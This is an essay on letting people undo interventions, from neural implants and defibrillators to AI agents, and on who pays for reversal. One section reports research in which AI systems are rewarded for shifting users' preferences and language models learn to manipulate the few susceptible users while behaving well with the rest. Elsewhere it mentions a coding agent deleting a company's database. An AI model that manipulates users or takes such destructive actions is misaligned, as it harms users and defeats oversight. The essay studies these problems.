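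On that basis, the woman and the man with the unwanted defibrillator made quite different requests. She seems to have accepted what her doctors told her about the consequences, but she valued hearing differently. He disputed whether he needed the device. Evidence can help with a factual dispute like his, but continuing to argue with someone who already accepts the facts only puts pressure on them.

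Suppose a care company's AI agent monitors an elderly man's flat for falls and has twice called an ambulance. If he wants it removed because he thinks it has never done anything useful, staff should show him the records of the two calls. If he would rather risk lying on the floor than have a camera in his bathroom, the records are irrelevant to his objection. Staff could offer a sensor without a camera, and if he refuses that too, they should remove the system.

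The cases also show that switching a device off does not always work as a compromise. *Device deactivation should be discussed when goals of medical care change* describes deactivating a defibrillator as painless, noninvasive and reversible, but it would have left the man just as exposed to a cardiac arrest and still with a device he found ugly. The woman refused deactivation outright. A pause preserves the choice to resume, but that choice is of little use if the person may not survive the pause or objects to having the device at all.

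### When the intervention has changed what someone wants

Unlike these patients, who wanted their implants out, one participant in an Australian trial wanted to keep hers, a device that warned people with epilepsy of coming seizures. The maker, NeuroVista, had implanted it in 15 people. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, software learned each patient's warning signs, and a handheld unit displayed the forecast.

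Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the participants. Patient 6 felt at first that the device was alien, but she came to depend on it and said that "it became me". She could bathe and bake safely, slept better and trusted her own decisions. Patient 3 had the same kind of device but became depressed again. Before the trial she had more or less pretended that her epilepsy did not exist. The unit was always beeping and always red, which made her feel sick all the time and not in control of what she was going to do.

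Patient 6's account closely matches that of Rita Leggett, whom the press later named. In 2013 the company ran out of money, and participants were advised to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy the device, offering to remortgage their house, according to press coverage quoted by jmason.ie (2024). Surgeons removed it anyway. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, describe the removal as non-voluntary and consider whether it violated her rights. She had agreed to the implant without knowing what living with it would be like, so any view she had then about removing it was partly a guess.

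Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, argue that such guesses should not be final. They separate two questions that a consent form tends to merge. The first is whether the participant validly agreed, before the operation, to have the device implanted and later removed. The second is whether the agreement to removal still has authority once the device has become part of how the person acts and thinks. The agreement may lose that authority even if the original consent was valid.

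They therefore want researchers to ask for consent again when the participant has learned to control the device reliably, when it begins to affect daily life or the sense of self, when the end of the trial approaches, and whenever the participant expresses a wish to keep it or have it removed. Signs that the device has become part of the person in this sense include relying on it every day, feeling distress at the thought of losing it, and blaming oneself for its errors. If it has, and keeping it is safe and technically feasible, the default should be to leave it in.

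But an exploitative product could produce the same signs. Someone whose friends have been displaced by a companion app will also rely on it daily and feel unable to give it up. Zhao and Lin list unhealthy dependence among the risks of keeping a device, but their signs don't distinguish it from healthy dependence. Hansson, who argues that patients have a strong right to keep implants that do the work of an organ, denies that feeling a device to be part of oneself is enough for such a right, since smartphones would then qualify. Not all implant users have this feeling either. One person interviewed for *What is it like to use a BCI?* said that using a brain-computer interface usually just felt like using a tool.

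An intervention can also change which further treatment a person wants. In *The heart in a bag*, a study of people who live with a mechanical heart pump, a caregiver reports that a patient no longer wants a transplant if he is comfortable with the pump. We can't tell from his preference alone whether he has learned something important about living with the pump or has begun to forget how ill he is.

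An intervention can itself cause the doubts about a person's judgement that lead others to refuse its reversal. Vooijs and colleagues found authors who worry that an implant may reduce a patient's capacity to decide about its removal. Had Patient 3 asked for removal, a doctor might have discounted the request because she was depressed, even though the device seems to have caused her depression. A deployer that discounts requests from people in distress will therefore be slowest to remove the systems that cause the most distress. Vooijs and colleagues also describe a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asked to keep her brain stimulation because she was clearly happier, although her symptoms had not improved. The publication does not report what her doctors decided.

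### AI systems that change preferences

Micah Carroll and colleagues examined the same problem for AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Methods for training an AI system to satisfy people usually assume that what people want stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues show that if the system can influence what people want, these methods may reward it for doing so, even when the people would not have wanted that influence.

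A hypothetical user of a companion app rates two ways of life from 0 to 10, once before using the app and again after a year of using it.

| Way of life | Rating before the app | Rating after a year with it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to the app most evenings and rarely sees friends | 2 | 9 |
| Does not use the app and sees friends every week | 8 | 4 |

The user ends the year with friends and a satisfaction of 8 if the system leaves their habits and tastes alone, but with the app and a satisfaction of 9 if it makes them dependent. A company that trains the system on year-end satisfaction therefore rewards it for creating the dependence.

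The company can't decide whether to remove the app just by asking the user, because the answer depends on when it asks. Life without the app is better by 6 points according to the ratings from before the app, but life with it is better by 5 points according to the later ratings. The company could adopt a rule that allows a change only if the user would approve of it both beforehand and afterwards. That rule would block the app, but also a language course that someone dreads in advance and loves in the end. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for when preferences change, and each either allowed influence that people would not want or was too cautious.

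A follow-up by Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. Although the users were simulated, the result is a reason not to rely on averages. A deployer that surveys its users might find that nearly all of them are content for good reasons and miss the few who are content because the system manipulated them.

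### The earlier self, the present self and a pause

There is a case for following the person's earlier wishes, which the intervention had not yet influenced. People sometimes arrange for this in advance with a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. *Ethical Challenges in Xenotransplantation and BCIs* discusses such contracts as a way to resolve conflicts between implant recipients and the companies and sponsors behind the implants.

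Zhao and Lin reject holding participants to an advance agreement to surrender an implant. Doctors do not generally hold competent patients to an advance directive after they have changed their minds, and a form signed before implantation should have no more force than that. Such an agreement may also mainly serve the sponsor, whereas Ulysses bound himself for his own benefit. A gambler who asks a betting site to refuse future requests to reopen an account is much closer to Ulysses, and the site should respect that instruction.

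In most other cases the present self has the better claim, because that person knows what the intervention is like and will have to live with the decision. A deployer can often suspend the intervention's influence before asking people what they want, so that they can compare life with and without it, as Pugh's Parkinson's patient could. The companion company could turn the app off for two weeks, send no messages about how much the companion misses the user, and then ask. The user may feel worse for the first few days because the habit is broken, so two weeks may be too short for some people.

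It also helps to consider which answer the deployer would prefer. A company that earns money from use has reason to encourage people to stay, so a request to leave is unlikely to result from its influence. A wish to stay is weaker evidence of what the person wants. In the NeuroVista trial, the pressure was to give up the device because the company could no longer support it, so Leggett's wish to keep it deserved more weight. This is only a rough guide, because friends, relatives and faults in the system also shape people's wishes.

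A waiting period can help because some side effects pass and some people ask for a reversal only because they are having a bad week. But it also keeps people in an intervention they have already rejected, and a deployer can use it to wear them down. The best compromise is to stop the intervention immediately and wait only before steps that can't be undone. If a user wants to leave the companion app, for example, the company can turn it off today and delete the conversations after 14 days, unless the user wants them deleted sooner. Waiting does not help a person who wants a company to destroy fake sexual images of them.

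### How requests get worn down

Organisations can defeat a request for reversal without refusing it. Some of the clearest evidence concerns intrauterine devices, contraceptives that a clinician places in the womb, where they can stay for years. Women usually need a clinician to remove them too. In *"She just told me to leave it"* (2016), Jennifer Amico and colleagues interviewed women about asking for early removal, and some described clinicians who resisted. *"I wish they could hold on a little longer"* (2017) is a companion study of physicians. Both are small interview studies, so they show how such resistance works but not how common it is.

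The doctors may have good motives, since early side effects often settle and the device is very good at preventing pregnancy. But doctors can repeat "give it a little longer" at the third appointment with as much truth as at the first, so the advice never includes a reason to stop waiting. The man with the unwanted defibrillator faced eight months of persuasion. Romanò's patient waited about five years from his first request, partly because the removal went ahead only after Italy passed a 2017 law guaranteeing patients' decisions about their treatment.

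Ending a treatment also feels different from never starting it. I.M. Matters (2008), a publication of the American College of Physicians, discusses a cardiologist who resisted a request to turn off a defibrillator that was working well. It argues that the cardiologist would never have forced the patient to get the device, and that forcing the patient to keep it is no better, because neither ethics nor American law distinguishes between withholding a treatment and withdrawing it. Lantos reports research in which clinicians found deactivating pacemakers more distressing than deactivating other cardiac devices, and cites a suggestion that a pacemaker may come to seem part of the patient.

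A European statement on turning off defibrillators near the end of life, to which Arnar and Boncinelli contributed, leaves the decision to the patient but lets a doctor refuse on grounds of conscience to carry it out. According to I.M. Matters, a doctor who objects should transfer the patient's care to someone else. A deployer's employee might reasonably object to removing an old man's fall detector, and the same arrangement would work there as long as a colleague promptly takes over the request.

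In software, obstruction is more often a hidden menu, a long queue or a call from staff whose job is to keep customers. A deployer can detect it by comparing the time people take to start using the system with the time they take to leave. Counting only the requests it decided would hide much of the problem. Suppose 100 people ask for a reversal, of whom 60 get one, 10 are refused and 30 give up before a decision. The deployer can truthfully report that it granted 86 percent of the requests it decided (60 of 70), even though only 60 percent of the people who asked got a reversal.

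### What researchers should promise people with implants

van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*, set out how trials should handle these decisions. They write "must" where the law already requires something, "should" where ethical guidelines do, and "it is recommended" where the support comes from academic literature. The guidance starts from European rules, and its recommendations did not go through a formal consensus process.

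Researchers must recheck what participants understand throughout the study. They can schedule some renewals of consent in advance, such as after successful screening, but others will follow events they can't schedule, such as when a partner who provides care leaves or the participant's mental state changes. Before the trial begins, participants should learn what care they will receive afterwards, how removal may harm them medically, psychologically or financially, and whether keeping or losing the device would prevent them from getting a later one. The doctors and nurses who treat a participant should not help obtain consent, because patients may find it hard to disappoint people they depend on.

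Participants must be able to withdraw at any time without giving a reason. This limits the earlier advice that deployers should record why people want to withdraw. Staff can ask, but they should make clear that the answer is optional and won't affect the decision.

Participants who leave a study must also have a choice about full or partial removal, and nobody may force surgery on them. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues recommend treating removal as a separate phase that needs its own consent. Since removal is sometimes medically necessary, researchers may exclude a volunteer who would refuse it under any circumstances, as long as they explain this openly at the start.

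For AI deployers, partial removal can cover data as well as tasks. A tenant might keep using a repairs agent but refuse to let it read her emails or to let the company train models on her data.

### A procedure for deployers

The medical cases and the guidance suggest the following procedure. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on an AI system, and the time limits are judgements that a deployer should adjust as it learns how long its cases take.

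1. *Let anyone the intervention affects make a request.* People should not need an account, a login or a reason, and they should be able to choose someone to ask for them. Staff do need to check that the request is genuine, which the Australian gym's booking system failed to do.

2. *Pause first.* Staff should stop the intervention on the day of the request and hold back any further step that would be hard to reverse. If a pause would be dangerous, as with the fall detector, they should explain the danger and let the person choose between keeping the system on for a few days and a substitute, such as a daily phone call.

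3. *Explain what will return.* A short written statement should cover what the person will get back, what will stay lost, and whether they could have the system again later. If the person disputes a fact, staff should show the evidence once.

4. *Find out who else would be affected.* Staff should contact anyone who would lose something and hear from them before deciding. The agent's own logs may not identify these people, so someone has to look beyond them.

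5. *Decide by a deadline.* Seven days seems reasonable for most requests, and one day where someone's income or home is at stake. If the deployer misses the deadline, the reversal should go ahead unless it would harm someone else or is itself impossible to undo. This removes the deployer's incentive to delay.

6. *Allow an appeal.* Someone who neither runs the system nor made the first decision should review any refusal, while the pause stays in force where it is safe. The refusal should come in writing with its reasons.

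The procedure should also limit the reasons for refusing a request. Serious harm to other people can justify a refusal, and so can a legal duty to keep a record. The deployer should not normally refuse because the person would be worse off, since that would let it override anyone whose values it doesn't share. The exception is a reversal that could quickly kill or gravely injure the person. If a patient asks a company to shut down software that controls an insulin pump, the company should bring in the patient's doctor to arrange another way of getting insulin, rather than simply shutting it down. The patient can still refuse the software.

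If there is real doubt about someone's capacity to decide, it should be assessed independently. Disagreeing with the deployer is not by itself a reason for doubt. Zhao and Lin distinguish people who lack capacity, who need someone to decide on their behalf, from people who are ambivalent, who need time and support to decide for themselves.

### When two affected people disagree

Suppose a housing association's AI agent assigns parking spaces. Ruth's space beside the entrance is usually empty, so the agent gives it to Omar, whose daughter uses a wheelchair. Neither asked for the change. Ruth works away for most of the month, but she has arthritis and needs to park near the door on the six or so nights she is home. She comes home on day 20, finds Omar's car in her space and asks for the space back on day 21. By then Omar has given up the garage he was renting nearby, and someone else has taken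 it.

Pausing is more complicated here than when only one person is affected, because whoever has the space during the pause benefits. Keeping the current arrangement favours Omar, and restoring the old one favours Ruth. The association can stop the agent from moving anyone else and let Ruth use the space on the nights she is at home that week, while staff help Omar's daughter in from another space. This will inconvenience both Ruth and Omar, but neither will lose much in seven days.

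Staff then have to give Ruth and Omar the same explanation. A reversal would give Ruth her space back, but Omar would still be without the garage. Each may know something the agent did not. For example, the agent had a record of how often Ruth parked but not of her arthritis, so it wrongly concluded that she did not need the space because she seldom used it.

One simple rule would be always to restore the earlier arrangement. This would prevent the association from creating a new entitlement by acting first and apologising afterwards. But it would treat Omar's daughter as an intruder, although her family did nothing wrong and has come to rely on the change. Another rule would give the space to whoever needs it more. That would probably favour Omar, whose daughter needs it every day, but Ruth would then lose something of hers whenever the agent found a needier neighbour.

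A better approach is to consider what the association would have done if it had asked both of them before the change. It might well have marked out a second space by the entrance. If that is still possible, Omar can keep his space and Ruth can have the new one. If there is room for only one, the association could fairly have put Omar's daily need ahead of Ruth's occasional one, as long as she got the next nearest space. The change could then stand on its merits, but Ruth would still be owed something because nobody consulted her.

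If the association would never have moved Ruth without her agreement, for instance because her lease includes that space, it should give the space back to her. It should then help Omar find another garage before his family has to leave, since the association's mistake led him to give up his old one. In either case the association should decide by day 28. The longer it waits, the more both families will arrange their lives around the temporary solution, and the harder any decision will be to carry out.

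Either of them can appeal. The reviewer should also check whether the agent has moved other residents who are rarely at home, because some may not have come back yet.

### Legal rights to contest and reverse

European law gives some people a right to challenge decisions that AI systems make about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

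The right covers only decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects. An organisation may argue that a decision was not solely automated because an employee approved it, although a token approval should not count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Losing a benefit would clearly count as a significant effect, but Ruth might struggle to show that losing a parking space does. The right to contest a decision also does not guarantee that its effects will be undone. A bank that reconsiders a loan refusal after a month may approve the loan after the house has been sold to someone else.

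Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses reversal more directly. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for credit, recruitment and public benefits, to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this requirement would apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a deployer should check which date now applies to its system.

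Article 14 gives the power to reverse an output to the overseer, who normally works for the deployer or on its behalf. It does not require the overseer to use that power when an affected person asks, or to repair any harm the output has already caused.

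## Who should pay for undoing an intervention

An overseer may have the power to reverse an AI system's output but no budget to repair the damage it caused. People in medicine and mining have had to decide who pays for such repairs, and in both fields the money has sometimes run out.

### What removal costs

Few researchers have estimated the cost of removing neural implants. Vooijs and colleagues reported a mean of $12,729 for removing a deep brain stimulator and €29,301 for removing a pulse generator, the part that supplies the current. The original studies support the $12,729 figure but not the €29,301 one.

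In *Cost of Deep Brain Stimulation Explantation Secondary to Infection*, Chen, Lambert and colleagues analysed the bills of 13 patients with infected implants at a hospital in Phoenix. Treatment cost an average of $75,505 for a patient who had two operations to try to save the hardware, then a removal, then a new implant. The attempts to save the hardware accounted for $21,816, the removal for $12,729 and the new implant for $40,960. The cost may differ for a patient who wants a working, uninfected device removed.

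The second figure, €29,301, is what a Dutch hospital spends to replace an infected generator immediately, according to Wetzelaer, Bouwens van der Vlis and colleagues (2018) in *Management of Hardware Related Infections after DBS Surgery*. The replacement operation accounts for €26,012 of this, and five days in hospital account for most of the rest. The paper gives no separate price for removal.

Vooijs and colleagues report median treatment costs of $42,140 for patients who had a spinal cord stimulator removed, compared with $27,822 for those who kept one. The patients who had theirs removed were also admitted to hospital more often, so the difference of about $14,300 isn't simply the cost of removal.

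In Phoenix, the new implant cost more than three times as much as the removal. Replacing an AI system may also cost more than removing it. A housing association can switch off its repairs agent for almost nothing, but it may have to hire and train telephone staff before tenants have a working service again. A budget that covers only the shutdown would then leave out most of the cost.

Patients can face large bills even when they want to keep a device. Replacing its battery can cost more than $15,000 without insurance, the bioethicist Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz told Sentinel Colorado, and American insurers typically don't pay for experimental devices. Vooijs and colleagues mention two patients with Parkinson's disease who went into crisis because they couldn't afford an emergency replacement.

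### The dispute over clinical trials

Researchers disagree about who should pay when a trial participant wants an implant removed. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Ethical Challenges of Human Research with Neural Devices*, trials and their funders do not always cover removal, and there is no standard practice for what researchers owe participants afterwards.

In 2019 Sierra-Mercado and colleagues, a group of clinicians and ethicists, argued that participants and researchers should share the burden of removing an implanted device. They accepted that participants arguably have a right to refuse to keep a device, and that the duty not to abandon participants can include paying for removal. But they argued that researchers need not pay if doing so is "incompatible with the sustainability of the research enterprise". In that case, a participant who wants an implant out for personal reasons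 may have to pay for the operation.

Hansson calls this argument remarkable because it ranks participants' basic rights below a project's finances. Everyone who joins a trial has the right to leave it. He argues that researchers who can't afford to let people exercise that right should not run the trial.

The physician and medical ethicist Joseph Fins proposes a broader duty, under which researchers who implant a device, and their sponsors, must provide and pay for the participant's continuing care. This would help people who want to keep their implants as well as those who want them removed. Hansson agrees that nobody should lose a beneficial implant for lack of money. He describes a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression in which the project would pay for removal or a rechargeable battery, but participants who had improved could keep the treatment only if they or a donor paid for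 it. Most trials were apparently less generous.

The best argument for Sierra-Mercado and colleagues' limit is that future patients also lose out if costs prevent a useful trial. This is a serious concern for lifelong support, which may involve decades of batteries, software and specialist appointments. It is much less convincing for removal, which is usually a single operation that researchers can budget for. At the Phoenix price, removing the implants of all 15 participants in a trial the size of NeuroVista's would cost about $191,000. Hansson therefore seems right about removal, but the duty Fins describes probably needs funding from beyond the individual research team.

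American law currently gives trial participants little help. *Identity Theft, Deep Brain Stimulation, and the Primacy of Post-trial Obligations* (Fins, Merner and colleagues, 2024) argues that failing to provide continued access breaches disability law. But *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that American courts have so far recognised no general right to such access and typically reject claims against sponsors. Insurers also frequently refuse to pay, so patients must pay themselves or rely on improvised help from researchers and clinicians.

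Hansson's rule is easy to apply to AI pilots. A council that wants to test an agent on 500 tenants should be able to pay for reversing what the agent does to all 500. If it can't, it should start with fewer tenants. The case for the rule is stronger here than in medicine, because the tenants may never have agreed to take part.

### When the company no longer exists

A duty to pay does little good once the company that owes it has closed. Second Sight made a retinal implant that gave some blind people limited artificial vision. Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues report in *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned* that the company laid off most of its workforce in 2020, leaving roughly 350 users with obsolete technology and no support. A user whose implant then failed had to leave it in the eye or find someone else to pay for surgery.

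Kouvas and colleagues list seven other companies that stopped supporting neural implants. When Autonomic Technologies collapsed in 2019, more than 700 people with its headache stimulator lost access to the software that doctors needed to adjust it. Money alone would not have solved their problem, so an AI deployer that sets aside funds for reversal should also deposit its saved records, undo scripts and passwords with someone who can use them if the deployer fails.

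van Stuijvenberg and colleagues recommend that the insurance for a trial explicitly cover the manufacturer's bankruptcy. European law already requires countries to ensure that participants can get compensation for damage from a trial, through insurance, a guarantee or something similar. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues also say that researchers should not start a study without enough money for participants to have an implant removed or to keep it. However, they describe dedicated insurance against a sponsor's bankruptcy as something that still needs evaluation, so researchers may not find a suitable policy to buy.

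Kouvas and colleagues suggest other arrangements, including escrow accounts, contributions from investors, and guarantees from public bodies. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically analysed why earlier companies failed, and they worry that heavy new rules would drive manufacturers away. Kouvas and one co-author have founded companies in the field, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in how strict the rules are.

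### Five possible payers

The money to undo an AI intervention could come from the organisation that caused the change, a company that profited from it, the affected person, an insurer or common fund, or the state.

| Who pays | Is it fair? | Does it encourage care? | Will the money be there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation that caused the change | Usually, especially if it didn't ask first | Yes, because every avoidable reversal costs it money | Only while it is solvent |
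| A company that profited | Often, if its product contributed to the harm | Yes, if it could have prevented the harm | Often not, because failed products earn little |
| The affected person | Only if they chose the change and knew the price of leaving | No, because the deployer's mistakes cost it nothing | Least likely for the people who lose most |
| An insurer or common fund | Yes, if riskier deployers pay more | Only if contributions depend on each deployer's record | Yes, up to the limits of the policy or fund |
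| The state | Only if it caused the harm or nobody else can pay | Not much, because taxpayers bear the cost | Nearly always, though it may arrive late |

The first answer is the best starting point, but it is often hard to say who caused a change. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the companies involved included the agent's maker, the model's developer, the cloud host and PocketOS itself. A renter at the counter can't be expected to work out each one's share. It is better for affected people to claim from one organisation, normally the deployer, which can then recover part of the money from its suppliers. Unlike the renter, the deployer chose those suppliers and has contracts with them.

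Charging the affected person for a reversal seems reasonable when they repeatedly ask for expensive changes and then want them undone. If a customer has an agent redesign a website four times and wants the first design back each time, the company can fairly charge for the fourth restoration. But even a small fee does harm when the person never asked for the change. Suppose an agent mistakenly overcharges 1,000 customers by €40 each, and the company charges €50 to reverse the mistake. No customer would gain by paying the fee, so the company would keep €40,000 that it should have returned.

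Charging the companies that profit from an intervention is most useful when the deployer is small and its supplier is large. A charity that uses a commercial agent may be unable to afford to reverse a mistake that affects thousands of people, while the agent's developer has earned fees from hundreds of such charities. The developer can also fix the fault for all of them. Charging the developer would be less fair if the mistake happened because the charity ignored the developer's warnings.

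Insurance and common funds can pay after a company has failed. The state can too, but if companies expect it to, they have less reason to set money aside. So the deployer should pay first, from money it has set aside in advance. Suppliers should reimburse it for their share, a fund or insurer should cover insolvency, and the state should pay only when all of these fail. This arrangement does not fully work when the deployer is the state, as two scandals over public benefits have shown.

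### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to identify people it thought had been overpaid benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lawfully claimed benefits while unemployed, averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. The government then asked them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

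In a 2021 judgment, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average.

The government conceded in a test case in November 2019 that averaging could not establish a debt. In July 2020 it began refunding people, without interest, and it cancelled the debts it had not yet collected. A class action brought another A$112 million, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid. That money had to cover legal costs as well as compensation for the time people had been without their money.

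A royal commission, an official inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Its evidence about what officials had known helped the claimants return to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. With the earlier settlement, compensation comes to A$587 million, on top of the refunds.

The government caused the harm and always had the money to repair it, but the second agreement came a decade after the scheme began, so being able to pay evidently does not ensure prompt payment. Because taxpayers funded the compensation, the people who designed the scheme were unlikely to feel the cost. Private companies that had collected debts for a fee might also have contributed under a rule that those who profit should pay, but their fees would have covered only a small part of the total.

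A refund returned the money someone had paid but did not undo the harm they had suffered in the meantime. Some people had borrowed or sold belongings to pay debts they did not owe. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters. For small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, it could demand a whole year's benefits back, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model used a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Unlike Robodebt, the affair resulted mostly from officials' decisions, harsh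 rules and the courts that upheld those rules, though the model influenced whom officials examined.

A parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Before resigning, it promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and the authorities had recognised about 40,000 of them by early 2025. Paying each of those parents the minimum would cost about €1.2 billion. With further compensation, debt relief, help for children and administration, the expected total rose from about €500 million in 2020 to well over €5 billion.

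The flat payment spared parents from having to prove each loss before getting any money. But it gave the same €30,000 to families with very different losses, and it attracted many applications that the authorities then had to assess and refuse. Parents who had lost more than €30,000 entered a second procedure, often after waiting years for the first. In early 2025, the government was still aiming to finish in about 2027.

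Parents who had borrowed to repay the tax authority might also have lost their compensation to creditors as soon as it arrived, so the government paused debt collection and took over many of the parents' debts. A deployer that calculated redress only from its own records could easily overlook such costs.

Some parents had lost jobs, homes or relationships. Authorities placed more than 1,600 children of affected parents outside the home between 2015 and 2021, according to Statistics Netherlands. The agency later found that such placements were no more common among affected families than among similar families, so the affair may not explain most of them. Compensation could not restore the lost years to any family that the affair did separate.

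In both countries, the organisation that had made the mistake also controlled the repair. A separate body with its own budget could have started paying while ministers and officials were still defending their decisions. It would have needed the power to identify affected people from government records, because many of those people had stopped trusting the agency that sent the letters.

### Setting money aside in advance

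Mining has the longest record of making companies fund a reversal before they begin. Since 1977, American law has required a coal company to provide a bond before it receives a permit. The regulator sets the amount to cover its own cost of restoring the land if the company walked away. A company that does the work gets part of the bond back after reshaping the land, more once plants have returned, and the rest after a further five years, or ten in dry regions.

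The staged release is worth copying. A deployer might get back half of its deposit after reversing an intervention and the rest six months later, once a check shows that affected people have what they were promised and the agent has not repeated the change.

Mining bonds have often been too small. The operator of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992 and left behind water contaminated with cyanide and metals. Its bond was a few million dollars, but the clean-up cost well over $100 million. The bond was based on the expected work of closing the mine, and most of the cost came from pollution that nobody had budgeted for. In 2021 the environmental group Appalachian Voices estimated in *Repairing the Damage* that restoring coal mines in seven eastern states would cost between $7.5 billion and $9.8 billion, but the available bonds totalled about $3.8 billion.

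Regulators let financially strong companies "self-bond", which meant promising to pay without depositing any money. Several of the largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. One of them, Alpha Natural Resources, had promised Wyoming $411 million, and the state settled for a priority claim to $61 million. The US Government Accountability Office recommended in 2018 that Congress end self-bonding. An AI company's assurance that it will "stand behind" its product is likewise a promise to pay with no money set aside.

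Pooling the money can also fail. West Virginia supplements companies' bonds with a common fund. When a company called ERP Environmental Fund ran out of money in 2020, it held more than 100 mining permits, and state officials warned that taking over all of them could overwhelm the common fund.

### Calculating a reserve

Suppose an AI system affects 10,000 people, 5 percent of them will ask for a reversal, and each reversal costs €2,000. The deployer needs

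10,000 × 0.05 × €2,000 = €1,000,000

or €100 for each affected person. The result is very sensitive to the share who ask.

| Share who ask | Requests | Total reserve | Per affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | €200,000 | €20 |
| 5% | 500 | €1,000,000 | €100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | €2,000,000 | €200 |
| 24% | 2,400 | €4,800,000 | €480 |

The last row uses the share of Gothenburg patients who had their pain stimulators removed by the end of the study. There is no reason to expect the same figure for an AI system, but it shows that a long-lasting intervention can have a removal rate far above 5 percent, even when people tried it first.

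If people decide independently, chance makes little difference. With a true rate of 5 percent, the number of requests will fall between about 457 and 543 in 95 percent of cases, so a reserve of €1.1 million would almost always be enough. But people affected by the same system don't decide independently, because one fault can harm thousands of them at once. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that everything goes normally and 3 percent ask for a reversal, and a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, after which 23 percent ask. The average is still 5 percent:

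(0.9 × 3%) + (0.1 × 23%) = 5%

Normally, the reversals cost €600,000 and a reserve of €1 million is more than enough. After a serious fault, they cost €4.6 million, which leaves the reserve €3.6 million short. A deployer that holds only the average amount will therefore run out of money in the situation the reserve is for.

Deployers can each set aside less money by sharing a fund if their faults are unrelated. Ten such deployers acting alone would each need €4.6 million to cover normal requests and a serious fault, or €46 million in all. A shared fund would need €6 million for the normal requests plus €4 million for each deployer that has a serious fault. A fund of €18 million could cover three serious faults, which would be enough about 99 percent of the time. Each deployer would contribute €1.8 million instead of €4.6 million.

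This saving disappears if all ten deployers use the same model and a single fault affects them all at once. The cost is then €46 million, and the fund is €28 million short. Anyone who runs a common fund for AI should record which models and tools its members depend on, and limit how much of the fund relies on any one of them.

A reserve can also create a bad incentive. If unused money goes back to the deployer, the deployer saves €2,000 each time someone gives up on a request. The regulator should base the reserve on how many people want a reversal, and release unused money only after an independent party has contacted a sample of those who never got one. The reserve should be held outside the company, in an account its creditors can't reach. It should also cover affected people who aren't customers, so the deployer can't fairly fund it by charging each of them €100.

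The €2,000 estimate may be wrong. It might cover the staff time needed to restore a record but not a tenant's moving costs or lost deposit. A deployer can improve the estimate by pricing the reversals it rehearses before launch, including the slowest, and revising the reserve each year.

### What the law covers now

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A substantial update can bring an older system under the directive,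 but the directive does not cover free open-source software supplied outside a business.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. If a defective agent deleted a family's only recordings of a dead parent, the family could have a claim. If they can retrieve the recordings from a backup at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate, so a working undo also reduces the manufacturer's liability.

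The directive doesn't cover many of the losses in this field. It excludes purely financial loss, and neither discrimination nor a breach of privacy is enough for a claim on its own. Under an equivalent law, the household that pays £120 too much on a tariff would have no claim, nor would the gym customer who lost a place in the queue. PocketOS could not claim for its database, because the directive doesn't allow claims by companies or for professional data. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a housing association that merely uses a defective agent would not normally be liable under it, although national law might still make the association pay.

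Other rules fill some of these gaps. Under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of the regulation, which may include an unlawful automated decision. National laws on contracts and negligence may also help, but they often require the claimant to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

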